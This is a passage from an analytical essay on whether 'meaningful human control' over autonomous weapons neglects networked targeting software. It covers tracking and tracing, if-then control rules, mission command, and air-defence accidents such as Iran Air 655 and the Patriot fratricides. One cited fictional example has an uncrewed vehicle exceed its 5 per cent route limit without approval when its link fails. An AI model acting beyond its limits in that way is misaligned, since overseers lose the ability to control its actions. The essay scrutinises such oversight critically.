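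Analysts of past operations also doubted that the final decision deserved so much attention. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that has long studied military operations, examined what had protected civilians in recent conflicts and concluded that a "trigger-pull approach", which relies on a person to make the last decision, would not protect them adequately. It proposed a safety net of good practice in targeting, policy and testing. Its evidence came from conventional warfare and so applies to autonomous weapons only by analogy. This is also a strength, because if human control at the trigger often failed to protect civilians when people did everything else, it is unlikely to do better when software does more.

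### Copenhagen and the name

On 15 and 16 November 2018 the Centre for International Law, Conflict and Crisis at the University of Copenhagen held a conference on artificial intelligence in warfare, subtitled "Beyond Killer Robots - Networked Artificial Intelligence Disrupting the Battlefield". The objection seems to have got its name there. In 2016 the critics had used other terms. Weber and Suchman wrote of the unit of analysis, and the Harvard lawyers wrote of war algorithms and "systems of systems". These critics had made most of the argument, but they had not explicitly accused the volume or the diplomats of leaving out "networked AI".

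The papers came out the next year in the *Journal of International Humanitarian Legal Studies*. The editorial, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Liu, Van Rompaey and Maas, 2019), turns the conference's subtitle into a question and lists the Internet of Things (objects that exchange data over a network) among its subjects. *New Issue* (2019), a blog notice of 18 July, lists articles in the same issue on satellite remote sensing, Microsoft's proposal for a "Digital Geneva Convention" and how to govern military AI when the technology keeps changing. Few of these subjects would come up in a discussion of armed robots.

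Hin-Yan Liu, one of the 2016 volume's editors, now argued that the legal debate had stalled because it focused on autonomy. An autonomous weapon seems to be partly an agent and partly an object, and lawyers had spent years asking who controls it, who is liable for it and whether it can comply with the law. Liu also considered two other framings, a networks approach and a systems approach, and concluded that the problems the autonomy framing raises are the easiest, because they are at least recognisable as legal problems, while the other two lead to difficulties for which the law has no ready response.

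Liu did not see this as a reason to return to the easier questions. He thought that pursuing the different approaches together would support a moratorium on deploying autonomous weapons. This proposal fits awkwardly with his diagnosis, because if the trouble lies in networks, a moratorium on one kind of device at the edge would leave most of the network running. A supporter could answer that it makes sense to stop autonomous weapons first, because they would turn the network's mistakes into deaths without even a formal human check. That answer makes the final decision the central issue again, as it was in the older debate.

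Léonard Van Rompaey argued in *Shifting From Autonomous Weapons to Military Networks* (2019) that diplomats and lawyers persistently imagined autonomous weapons as replacements for human soldiers. A soldier has one body and one mind, so people expected the technology to have a body and to think as an individual. These expectations are irrelevant to what the technology does, and they exclude technology that matters. For example, a target-ranking program running on a server has no body of its own, and its output may combine data from dozens of sensors with the choices of many analysts.

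As a remedy, Van Rompaey proposed studying military networks as sociotechnical systems, in which people and technology produce a result together. Investigators would then ask how the technology interacts with human decisions and influences them. Van Rompaey meant this as practical advice about adapting the laws of war, not just as a more accurate description.

There is good evidence that the picture was influential in the first years of the talks. Gubrud (2015) reported a sense among participants that they should concentrate on weapons that apply "kinetic" force directly, to avoid arguments about cyber weapons that disrupt computers and networks. In the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016), the political scientist Frank Sauer described a tacit understanding in Geneva that the main subject was future, mobile platforms with sensors, computers and decision-making algorithms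 on board. Limiting the subject to platforms with these components on board excludes the networked AI that Van Rompaey wanted to include.

By 2019 the objection was less fair to some of its possible targets. As early as 2013, Article 36 had described a weapon whose parts sit in different places. Sauer later cited Van Rompaey and agreed that it had taken considerable effort in the first two or three years of the talks to stop treating the weapons as one-to-one substitutes for soldiers. That change did not bring decision-support software into the talks, however. Delegates could accept that a weapon might be spread across a network and still discuss only networks that attack without a person's approval.

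### A list of 1,000 targets

These writers said that focusing on weapons leaves out systems that are not weapons, that it means looking for the decision too late in the process, and that no single person or device makes the decision. Each of these three claims can be true without the others.

Suppose software at a headquarters lists 1,000 buildings as military targets and is wrong about 100 of them. Officers review every building. They approve all 900 correct ones and remove 20 of the 100 wrong ones.

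Wrongful approvals = targets listed × error rate × share of errors missed

That gives 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 80. Piloted aircraft then bomb 980 buildings, 80 of them by mistake, and an officer has signed off on each of those 80 strikes.

#### Systems that are not weapons

This chain contains no autonomous weapon, because the software cannot fire and the aircraft have crews. The aircraft would hit the same 80 buildings even if states had already adopted the treaty that Human Rights Watch wanted and every army obeyed it. The objection is therefore correct, at least for rules that begin with a definition of autonomous weapons.

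The standard of meaningful human control may not have the same gap. The person at the "fire" button in Article 36's example could be using any weapon. The standard therefore covers the chain in principle, but the treaty proposals built around it mostly do not.

How much the omission matters depends on how many of the software's errors the officers catch, which discussing definitions cannot settle. If the army dismissed the officers and let the software direct the strikes by itself, the number of wrongful strikes would rise from 80 to 100. A ban on autonomous weapons would prevent that rise and so save 20 buildings, but it would not prevent the other 80 wrongful strikes. If the officers caught 90 of the 100 errors, the ban would protect 90 buildings and leave out only 10. People therefore have reason to care most about keeping human review if they think it works well, and to look at the software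 if they think it works badly.

#### A decision that comes too early to see

The claim about timing is about where an effort to reduce the 80 would do the most good. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Change | Errors on the list | Share caught in review | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20% | 80 |
| Officers catch twice as many errors | 100 | 40% | 60 |
| Software makes half as many errors | 50 | 20% | 40 |
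| Both | 50 | 40% | 30 |

Halving the errors on the list helps more than doubling the officers' success. To get down to 40 by review alone, the officers would have to catch 60 per cent of the errors, three times as many as they did. As long as reviewers miss most errors, improving the list has the greater effect. But a rule about the moment of approval does not cover who tested the software, what data went into it, or why somebody set its threshold so low that it listed 1,000 buildings instead of 500.

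The last check is still necessary. Suppose that after the list is complete, soldiers leave 10 of the 900 correct buildings and families move in, so those buildings are no longer lawful targets. However good the list is, only a person or a sensor looking at the buildings shortly before the strike can detect the change. The objection is a good argument against putting all of the control at the end, but not for removing control from there. Ekelhof's pilot in the cloud could not have noticed the families either, so that kind of mission is a concern as well as software.

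#### Nobody in particular decides

The decision to destroy each of the 80 buildings can correctly be attributed to several people, although the signatures seem to show that one person made it. A named officer signed for each building and could have refused, and officers did refuse 20 times. But software chose the building from all those in the city, using a threshold that an engineer had set and data that an analyst had selected, for purposes that a commander had laid down. If any one of these four people had acted differently, the building would have stood.

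Dividing the work also hides the problem from the people doing it. If 50 officers review 20 buildings each, an officer will receive two errors on average and catch 0.4. The chance of not catching an error at any one building is roughly 0.98, so the chance of catching none in 20 buildings is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent. About two thirds of the officers will therefore never catch the software in a mistake, and most of them would sincerely report that it had not been wrong in their experience. The officers each control a decision, in some sense, but cannot see from their own reviews that one building in ten should not be on the list.

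Adding more officers does not necessarily help. A second group that also caught a fifth of the errors, independently of the first group, would reduce the wrongful approvals from 80 to 64. But the number would stay at 80 if the second group read the same summaries and found them persuasive for the same reasons.

Someone still has a legal duty, because Additional Protocol I binds planners as well as the person who gives the order. Blame is harder to assign, because everyone in the chain may have acted reasonably.

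PILAC's three routes give different results here. Criminal law requires an individual with a guilty mind, and there might be none in the 80 cases. A claim against the state would not require choosing between the officer and the engineer if both served in its armed forces, but it would require showing that the state had broken a rule, and an honest mistake after reasonable precautions may not break one. Scrutiny does not require a culprit. An auditor who picked 100 of the 980 approved buildings at random, and could establish what each had contained, would expect to find about eight mistakes. That would be enough to show that something was wrong with the list, even though most of the officers who had used it had noticed nothing. But it is hard to establish what a building contained when it no longer exists and the auditor may not be able to enter the territory.

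### The need for a bounded object

The most common answer to the critics is that a treaty must define what it covers. States can prohibit landmines because they can say what a landmine is, count the stocks and watch them being destroyed, but nobody can do this with "the network". The Danish Institute for International Studies made this point in the title of a commentary, *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*. If the category grows to include satellites, databases and the officers who read them, a government can object that the treaty would cover its entire army, and under the CCW's consensus rule one objection is enough to block a treaty.

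This is partly an argument about tactics, and the tactics have been reasonable. The delegates whom Gubrud described avoided cyber weapons because they already had enough to argue about. But by drawing that boundary, they limited which harms they could discuss. Article 36 acknowledged this in *Target profiles*, which expanded on a statement to the CCW's expert group in March 2019. It said that policy requires simplification, and that simplification is "necessarily political" because somebody has to make choices and fix meanings.

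Article 36 also showed that the subject can be bounded without being a single machine. It proposed defining the subject by a technological process instead of a physical structure. In that process, force follows when sensor data match a target profile, whether the sensor, the computer and the missile sit in one casing or on three continents. This deals well with Van Rompaey's complaint about bodies. It does much less to address the list of 1,000 buildings, because there force follows from an officer's signature and not from a sensor match.

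A second answer is that writers on autonomous weapons had already considered larger systems. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, Horowitz (2016) divided the subject into three categories: munitions, platforms and operational systems. The last category covers the running of military operations rather than a single missile or aircraft, so it is close to the planning software that the Defense Science Board had in mind. A year earlier, Horowitz and Scharre had also counted the targeting process as part of a weapon system.

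This is a fair correction to anyone who says that the whole field thought only of robots, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. A category for operational systems within a study of autonomous weapons covers software that runs an operation by itself. The critics' difficult case is large software with a person approving each strike. The study excludes such software, whatever its size, because it is not autonomous in the relevant sense.

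Sauer gave the most considered defence of a narrow question in *Stepping back from the brink*, an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*. The issue is dated April 2020, but Cambridge University Press only put the article online on 3 February 2021. Sauer agreed with much of the criticism. He thought that trying to define autonomous weapons as a category had been a mistake from the beginning, since almost any weapon can be given autonomous functions and nobody can detect those functions from the outside. He also quoted the lawyer Maya Brehm's observation that some parts of such a weapon are intangible and may be far apart, so it is unclear where the weapon "begins and ends".

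From this, Sauer drew the opposite conclusion to the Copenhagen group's. He argued that because the weapon has no clear boundaries, states should stop looking for them and instead regulate which functions a machine may perform and which a person must. The answer could vary with the target and the place. He compared a frigate briefly defending itself at sea against incoming missiles with a tank firing its gun in a city. The frigate's system can select targets and fire by itself while the ship remains under human control, through its design and the way its crew uses it. In the city, he argued, a person who understands the situation should trigger every shell.

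He then limited the discussion to selecting and engaging a target because, he said, most of the effects that worried people came from giving up human control over those two functions. For autonomy in earlier stages, he referred readers to Arthur Holland Michel's article "The Killer Algorithms Nobody's Talking About", published in *Foreign Policy* on 20 January 2020.

The restriction is deliberate, not the oversight that Van Rompaey complained of. It also has a practical merit, since a duty to keep people in control of two functions is short enough for a treaty and does not depend on what the hardware looks like. Whether it leaves out networked AI depends on what "selecting" means, which Ekelhof's account of the targeting process makes harder to settle. If an officer selects a building by approving it from a list, then people performed the critical function 980 times in the example, and the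 80 mistakes do not break the rule. If the software selected the buildings and the officers merely failed to object, then a machine performed the function, and a rule that covers only the last two steps would apply to the headquarters as well as to the weapon.

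## 2018 to 2026: proposals to extend control from the single attack to the whole system

Whether approving a building from a list counts as selecting it depends on what the officer understood and what would have changed the decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, built both points into a definition of control. Their paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Neither condition is defined in terms of a weapon, an attack or a particular moment, so both can apply to a network.

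### Tracking and tracing

The conditions come from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with agoraphobia who cannot go outside to help an injured stranger fails the first requirement, because even a strong reason does not change what they do. Someone who acts because of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and apply both requirements to the people and machines together.

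*Tracking* means that the system responds to whichever human moral reasons apply in the situation, however many layers of software and equipment lie between a person and the effects. The test for tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and concerns what the system would do if the facts were different. It would report children at the target if they were there, and only then. The system must also act on such facts, so that an attack stops when the commander's reason for it disappears.

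Correct results are therefore not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

*Tracing* means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who is in a position to understand both the system's capabilities and possible effects and that others may legitimately hold that person responsible. A drunk driver has lost control by the time of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Similarly, control over a network may lie with someone other than the last operator. Airline pilots normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in an emergency, so they should establish beforehand that it will let them do what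 they ought to do, and its designers must make it possible for them to find out.

The same person has to understand both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use. If the programmers know the limits but assume that commanders will answer for the weapon's use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition. This is a convincing account of how responsibility gets lost in an organisation, because it applies even when everyone acts in good faith and the weapon can be understood.

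Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also answer Roorda's argument that NATO's targeting procedures can keep autonomous weapons under control. They agree that nobody has to be close to the strike in space or time, but object that a procedure can require commanders to understand a weapon without giving them the ability to do so. Commanders would have to judge, among other things, whether the enemy could tamper with the software and whether their staff could switch the weapon off at once.

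### From sensor to strike

Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy headquarters in a city and spare its clinics. Drones and radio receivers collect data on the buildings, and software ranks them by how likely each is to be a headquarters. An officer approves some of them, and a missile flies to the coordinates of each approved building. The software learned from data in which headquarters ran generators at night and houses did not.

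The developers test the software on 100 headquarters and 100 houses, and it classifies all 200 correctly. Then someone adds 20 clinics to the test, which also run generators at night. The software classifies all 20 as headquarters, but its overall accuracy is still 91 per cent (200 of 220 buildings).

If the officer recognises the clinics and rejects them, the whole chain still tracks the commander's reasons in this respect, although the software does not. Judging the whole chain is therefore fairer than judging one device, but each part can fail in its own way.

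| Part of the chain | How tracking can fail | How tracing can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The data are hours old, or cannot show that there are patients inside | Technicians know the blind spots, but not that anyone uses the data to choose targets |
| Ranking software | It responds to generators instead of headquarters | Engineers know about the clinics, but assume that the officer will answer for any strike |
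| Officer | Approval is so quick that contrary evidence would not change it | The officer accepts responsibility, but believes the software is almost always right |
| Missile | It flies to the coordinates even if the building's use has changed | The crew knows the missile, but not why anyone chose the building |

Telling the officer that the software confuses clinics with headquarters could meet the tracing condition, since someone would then both know the weakness and accept responsibility. The tracking condition might still not be met, because an officer with ten seconds for each building may be unable to tell which ones are clinics.

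Developers can partly check tracking by changing one morally relevant fact and seeing whether the result changes, as with the clinics, but only for facts that somebody has thought of. Lucy Suchman, in a chapter of Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), recalls a related distinction that the computer scientist David Parnas drew in the 1980s, when the United States was planning a vast missile defence. Simulated tests can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification fits the conditions of a real war.

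Tracing can also be partly checked, because investigators can ask what each person in the chain knew and what training they had. It is much harder to establish whether an officer felt responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this feeling matters, because reliance on computers can weaken it.

Later work tried to make the account easier to use. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worked on the tracking condition for cars that can switch between manual and automatic driving. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tried to resolve an ambiguity in the theory. Cars are an easier case than targeting because traffic law supplies many of the reasons a car should respond to. In the city, the commander may want speed, the legal adviser caution and the government a quick end to the war. The definition of tracking does not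 settle whose reasons count, so people have to decide that separately, on moral grounds.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that both conditions hold even when a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly to blame. Control in this sense is necessary for acting well but does not guarantee it.

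Article 36 had wanted a human legal judgement about each attack. Tracking and tracing require less. A network could be under meaningful human control even if nobody had considered the particular building it struck, as long as the system responded to the right reasons and somebody earlier in the chain understood it. The people inside would lose the assurance that a person had judged their case. They would also lose the chance of a soldier's mercy, which *Programmed to Obey* emphasises. Engineers could program some restraint of that kind, but only for situations they had foreseen.

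### Matching control to the weapon and its use

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), called the standard at that time "little more than an empty box". They defined it differently from the Delft philosophers, keeping control close to the attack but no longer seeking one formula for every weapon.

They began with three common objections to autonomous weapons, which concern unlawful harm, gaps in accountability and human dignity. From each they derived a role for a person:

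- The *fail-safe actor* prevents a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or causing excessive harm.
- The *accountability attractor* has enough of a part in the decision for a court to attribute a violation to them.
- The *moral agency enactor* ensures that a moral agent, and not a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

The roles do not determine how closely anyone must supervise a given weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore proposed "if-then" rules in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019). The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it is used and how it works. The "then" part prescribes one of Noel Sharkey's five levels of control. By default a person must choose the target, either unaided or from several that a program suggests (levels 1 and 2). States could agree on exceptions for particular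 weapons and uses.

Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, shows how an exception would work. If a weapon is purely defensive and shields inhabited places from incoming rockets and shells, level 4 may be enough, meaning the program selects and fires at targets while a person supervises and can veto. The operator can stop a malfunction and is responsible for leaving the system on, and the targets are not people. Amoroso and Tamburrini admit that an operator may be unable to follow a sudden mass attack. They suggest a display that uses colour to show how closely each incoming object resembles a known projectile, so that the operator notices unusual ones.

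That exception does not cover the British Brimstone missile when it searches for its own target inside a box the operator has drawn. The operator must believe that the box contains valid targets, or the missile would be wasted, but does not choose which one it hits. Firing several missiles at one particular line of tanks counts as level 1, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, because the operator has chosen the whole line.

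The exception for planned targets matters most for networked AI. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow level 3, in which a person merely approves the program's selection, when the target is known in advance. They reason that people have already made the decision during planning, so the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. That reasoning no longer holds if ranking software put a building on the target list and an officer accepted it in ten seconds. The rule then needs another condition about who or what developed the target.

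Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal would require weapon systems to give operators information they can understand and an explanation of why the system recommends an action. Systems that cannot provide these would be incompatible with meaningful control. In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini thought that most deep neural networks, which are used in much image recognition, could not provide them. But they wrote the requirement for weapon systems, so a treaty would have to extend it to separate software that supplies the targets.

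This is the easiest to check of the proposals to specify control. States would declare which weapons they exempt from the default and why. Amoroso and Tamburrini also take up a 2013 idea from Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, under which states would keep records of every engagement and hand them to a treaty organisation if there was enough evidence of illegal autonomous operation. The records could show whether the screen displayed one target or five, but not whether the officer thought about all five. Still, if an officer had picked the first target in 490 of 500 cases, an inspector would have a reason to question how the officer was choosing.

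This approach preserves most of the concept of meaningful human control, because control still means control over an attack. Its drawbacks are that most of the work before the attack remains outside the rules and states have to negotiate every exception.

### From control to command

Some machines act too fast for anyone to intervene, and others do so little for so long that nobody could stay attentive. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) gives the examples of weapons that fire automatically at incoming missiles and uncrewed vehicles that cross the deep ocean at a few knots. Swarms contain too many machines for one person to follow.

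Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes an "advance control directive", in which people with the necessary authority, advised by experts, would decide beforehand what an autonomous system may do in future situations. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. The people writing the directive would first get to know the system through training, trials and simulation. A simulation could slow down a cyber defence so that they could examine each of its decisions, or shorten a long undersea patrol enough to hold their attention.

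A written directive would be a good basis for investigating an incident, because lawyers could compare what the system did with what the directive allowed and see who had signed it. But Devitt proposes only a method, without particular legal or ethical requirements, so a directive could be strict or almost empty. Devitt also leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for such a contract.

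The medical analogy is weakest on consent. A patient's directive has authority because it concerns the patient's own body, while a commander's directive concerns other people, who have not consented to it. Lieblich and Benvenisti's objection to binding discretion in advance also applies, because an advance control directive deliberately does this.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, go further and would replace the language of control altogether. They take control to mean that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. In their view, such control defeats the purpose of autonomy, slows decisions and depends on a communications link that an enemy can jam. They prefer mission command, a practice with Prussian origins in which commanders state the purpose and limits of a mission and let subordinates decide how to achieve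 it. A machine could receive part of a mission, divide it up and delegate the pieces to other machines. The proposal covers all military AI, so it would include the ranking software.

Their fictional example is a medical evacuation. A soldier is badly wounded and aircraft cannot get through, so the commander sends the soldier to surgery in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses one partly hidden from the enemy. The vehicle must report back, with a recommendation, if leaving the planned route adds more than 5 per cent to the travel time. It first slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's request for permission does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander finds out partway through and approves.

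Hepworth and colleagues regard this as mission command working well. For an ambulance it probably is, since waiting could kill the patient and the detour does little harm. An attack is different because approval afterwards cannot undo civilian deaths. If the commander has set a limit on expected civilian harm, the machine's estimate rises above it, and the link fails, the machine might still strike because the purpose was to destroy the headquarters. A commander could avoid this by ordering the machine to hold fire whenever it loses contact, but would then lose some of the speed and resilience for which Hepworth and colleagues want command.

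The objection that control through planning is too loose predates both papers. In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini criticised the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise meaningful control in a "wider loop", when they plan an attack. They accepted that this might work for targets known in advance. But they argued that if a weapon searches for targets after launch, conditions may change, and the state then owes civilians a duty of care that no one is in a position to fulfil. They noted that the ICRC had also told the CCW's experts that control in the wider loop does not adequately reflect what the law requires.

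Supporters of command can reply that armies have always held commanders accountable for subordinates they cannot watch. Hepworth and colleagues argue that there is always a chain of responsibility, because people made the decisions that led to the machine's deployment. An article on Just Security, a website on law and national security, argues that the debate often overlooks the judgement commanders exercise through testing, training, mission limits and rules of engagement.

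These are good points about whom to blame, but they don't show that anyone could have prevented the harm. The comparison with human subordinates is also incomplete, because a lieutenant can refuse an unlawful order and may go to prison for obeying one. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not apply to machines.

Command is hard to check, even though inspectors could read the orders, the certificates and the vehicle's log. The commander in the example wanted the vehicle to save the soldier's life, stay hidden and avoid delay. These aims conflict, so almost anything the vehicle did could count as serving one of them. A numerical limit such as 5 per cent is easy to check, but the vehicle was free to exceed it. Command in this sense no longer requires a person to decide on the attack, or even to know about it in advance.

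In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues for extending meaningful human control, still under that name, to the US Defense Department's artificial intelligence in general, with large language models in mind.

### Control over the war itself

An army could meet every one of these conditions in a war it had no right to start. Suchman addresses this in *Il/legal War* (2025), the chapter in which she recalls Parnas's distinction. She considers meaningful human control a powerful tool against the automation of weapons, but objects that it does little to challenge the assumption that people can rationally control warfare.

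Suchman therefore extends the standard from the operation of weapons to the democratic control of war. Her main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. She draws on the philosopher Judith Butler's work on how dehumanising images make a war seem legitimate. She also wants disarmament and demilitarisation taken seriously as ways to achieve security.

In the city example, suppose the software makes no mistakes, the officer examines every building carefully, and every missile hits a headquarters. If the invasion was illegal, the war is still illegal, however carefully each attack was controlled. None of the other proposals addresses this problem.

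The laws of war bind both sides equally, whoever started the fighting, so even an aggressor's soldiers have a duty to spare civilians. If control counted as meaningful only in a lawful war, an aggressor could conclude that careful targeting no longer mattered. Suchman's proposal is therefore better as an additional demand than as a replacement for control over attacks.

Some of it would be easy to check, because parliamentary votes are public, unlike an officer's attention. But a vote is weak evidence of real control. The US Congress authorised the use of force against Iraq in October 2002, yet Suchman herself says American citizens demonstrably lack democratic control over their country's foreign policy. A vote for war also doesn't determine whether a particular building should be attacked.

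Suchman also objects to the word "human". Citing the political theorist Lauren Wilcox, who draws on Black feminist and decolonial scholarship, she points out that the supposedly neutral term has a history of racial violence and colonial rule, in which some people did not count as fully human. A demand for human control does not specify which people will have control or who is likely to be targeted.

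This is part of a wider complaint that the debate relies on too few kinds of knowledge. Bächle and Bareis, who edited the volume containing Suchman's chapter, observe that publications on autonomous weapons often focus on legal, political or ethical consequences, and cite the 2016 Cambridge volume as an example. They want researchers to study how such discussions, together with fiction, war games and national policies, shape what people believe these weapons are. Their contributors write about robots in film, narratives of weaponised AI in India, public debate in Japan, and the carbon emissions and rare earths behind future combat aircraft. To broaden the discussion, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, recommends thinking about agency instead of control, because people and AI systems shape decisions together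 and nobody can understand either in isolation.

The complaint is only partly fair to the Cambridge volume, which included Weber and Suchman's chapter. It is also unclear how a treaty could require a broader range of knowledge, or what an army should do differently after reading about robots in film. But some of the missing knowledge is practical. Anyone living near a clinic in the city could have told the developers that it runs a generator at night. Developers who consult only engineers, officers and lawyers may never think to add clinics to the test, and the software will then continue to score perfectly.

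## Evidence from air defences and targeting networks in use

Armed forces used weapons that fire automatically long before the talks in Geneva began, and they now also use software that finds targets for people to approve. The record of both helps test the objection that meaningful human control leaves out networked AI. A failure supports the objection if it would probably have happened even if an attentive person with good information and enough time had made the final decision. If such a person would probably have prevented it, the armed force had not applied the original standard of meaningful human control.

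### Air defences and their accidents

Opponents of autonomous weapons have often treated air defences as acceptable. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control", because they work within tight limits, shoot at munitions and let a person override them. Bode and Watts (2021) disagreed in *Meaning-less Human Control*, arguing that decades of upgrades had left operators watching the weapon rather than controlling it.

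The two political scientists catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated, and described how each became more automated. They gauged human control roughly, by how fast a system responds and how many targets it can track or engage at once. In automatic mode, five of the short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to firing at it, so an operator who needs three seconds to notice the target has about three left to judge it.

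Bode and Watts then examined accidents involving four systems.

| Aircraft shot down | System | Deaths | Time to decide | What the crew lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, July 1988 | Aegis, on the American cruiser Vincennes | 290 | About 4 minutes | A correct reading of the aircraft's altitude |
| A British Tornado and an American F-18, March and April 2003 | Patriot | 3 | About 1 minute for the Tornado | Knowledge of the software's weaknesses |
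| Malaysia Airlines 17, July 2014 | Buk | 298 | Unknown | Probably any link to civilian air traffic data |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752, January 2020 | Tor-M1 | 176 | About 10 seconds | Contact with commanders and a picture of other air traffic |

The Patriot case is the best evidence that control had eroded. The software misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Its criteria were based on the many such missiles in use worldwide rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado also did not respond to an electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft. Exercises had already shown that both the classification and the query were unreliable, but the army trained its crews to trust the system and had cut their training because it was so confident in the automatic mode. The officer who decided to fire was a 22-year-old second lieutenant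 who had just finished training. Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in that campaign hit friendly aircraft.

An experienced officer who knew about these faults might well have held fire, so the accident partly shows that the army had not applied the original standard. But it also supports the objection, because other people had written the faulty criteria long before the war, and the crew could not have corrected them by paying more attention at the console.

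The shooting down of Iran Air 655 involved a network more directly. Linked ships shared a number for each aircraft they tracked. Aegis automatically changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131, the number the frigate Sides was using, and 4474 passed to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain of the Vincennes did not know about the change. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have got information about the American aircraft. The crew told the captain that the airliner was descending towards the ship, although their own system showed it climbing.

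The Sides had the same radar data but no Aegis system. Its captain did not fire, because the aircraft had not behaved like a combat aircraft. This suggests a person could have made the right decision with the information available, even though the network had made that harder. The Pentagon's inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress had probably contributed to the error. The navy nevertheless spent seven years on research that led to changes in the displays.

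A better network would probably have helped the crews in the other two cases. The Buk launcher appears to have operated without its usual command and radar vehicles, and the Tor crew tried to get authorisation but could not reach their superiors. It is unclear whether either launcher was in automatic mode, so neither case proves that automation was to blame. Iran said its crew had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. This suggests manual operation, because airliners and cruise missiles fly so differently that the software is unlikely to have misidentified one as the other.

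Since 1987 American law has prohibited ballistic missile defences from using lethal fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority", but nobody has defined an affirmative decision. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, thought that in practice it could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the control station.

The study cannot show how often supervision fails, because Bode and Watts chose well-known accidents and did not compare them with ordinary engagements. The Patriot's two errors in 11 engagements are an exception, but the sample is small. Much of the catalogue also relies on public descriptions, including manufacturers' advertising. Bode and Watts support a new treaty and published the study with the campaign group Drone Wars UK.

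A writer on War on the Rocks, a defence website, draws a different conclusion from the same difficulty, arguing that some weapons work better without a person in the loop, such as ship defences that have to react faster than people can. Both sides accept that nobody can deliberate over each shot in six seconds, but they disagree about whether states should slow the weapon down or stop pretending that someone controls each shot.

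Bode and Watts wanted international law to require that operators understand how the system chooses targets, understand the situation, and be able to question what the system proposes. They considered the operator's interaction with the system at the moment of use more decisive than control during research and development. Their study therefore mostly supports a stricter version of the original standard, although critics who want to look beyond the operator can also use it.

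### How practice sets norms

If supervision had become this weak, a treaty requiring "human control" might only confirm it. Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, explain how this could happen. They define a norm as a shared idea of what is appropriate, which need not be a law. They argue that armed forces create norms by repeatedly using weapons in the same way, often before diplomats discuss the matter and without anyone stating the norm. Their main precedent is the armed drone. No treaty authorised a new kind of targeted killing, but some states came to regard the practice as acceptable once they had drones.

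Huelss (2019), in *Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force*, calls the results "procedural norms". These only describe the proper way to get a task done, whereas legal norms prohibit things and ethical norms define what is right. He again uses the Patriot as an example. The inquiry cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado because they had followed procedure. In effect, it accepted a minute of trusting the software as adequate human control, although nobody had debated whether it was.

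This is a plausible account of how a low standard becomes normal, but it is hard to test, because soldiers may repeat a practice for convenience or for lack of an alternative, without thinking it right. The Patriot case also contains evidence against the theory, since the accidents led the American military to reject the existing practice, at least for a while. The military required crews to get specific permission from an air force controller before firing, although this left them too little time to use the system against ballistic missiles.

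The campaigners' own statement about Iron Dome and Phalanx is the better evidence for the theory. By 2020, even people who wanted a ban were citing an operator's power to override a fast automatic weapon as a reason to accept the weapon. Horowitz and Scharre's components of meaningful control, which they took from weapons in use, also support the theory.

Huelss extends the argument to software that has no weapon attached. SKYNET, an American surveillance programme, applied machine learning to data from 55 million mobile phone users in Pakistan to find unusual patterns of behaviour. It identified Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist at Al Jazeera, as a possible member of al-Qaeda. His travel and calls were unusual because he was reporting on such groups.

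Nobody had specified in advance what made a person suspicious, since SKYNET derived that from how everyone else behaved. An officer deciding on a strike might see a name and a file without knowing that the suspicion began with a statistical comparison. This case supports the objection more clearly than the air defence accidents do. But SKYNET was only meant to inform targeted killing, and a wrong entry in a database does not show how many strikes followed from such entries.

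### Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video, because its analysts could no longer keep up with the footage. The project has since grown into the Maven Smart System. The Conversation, a news site written largely by academics, mentions the system's use in the Middle East and Ukraine.

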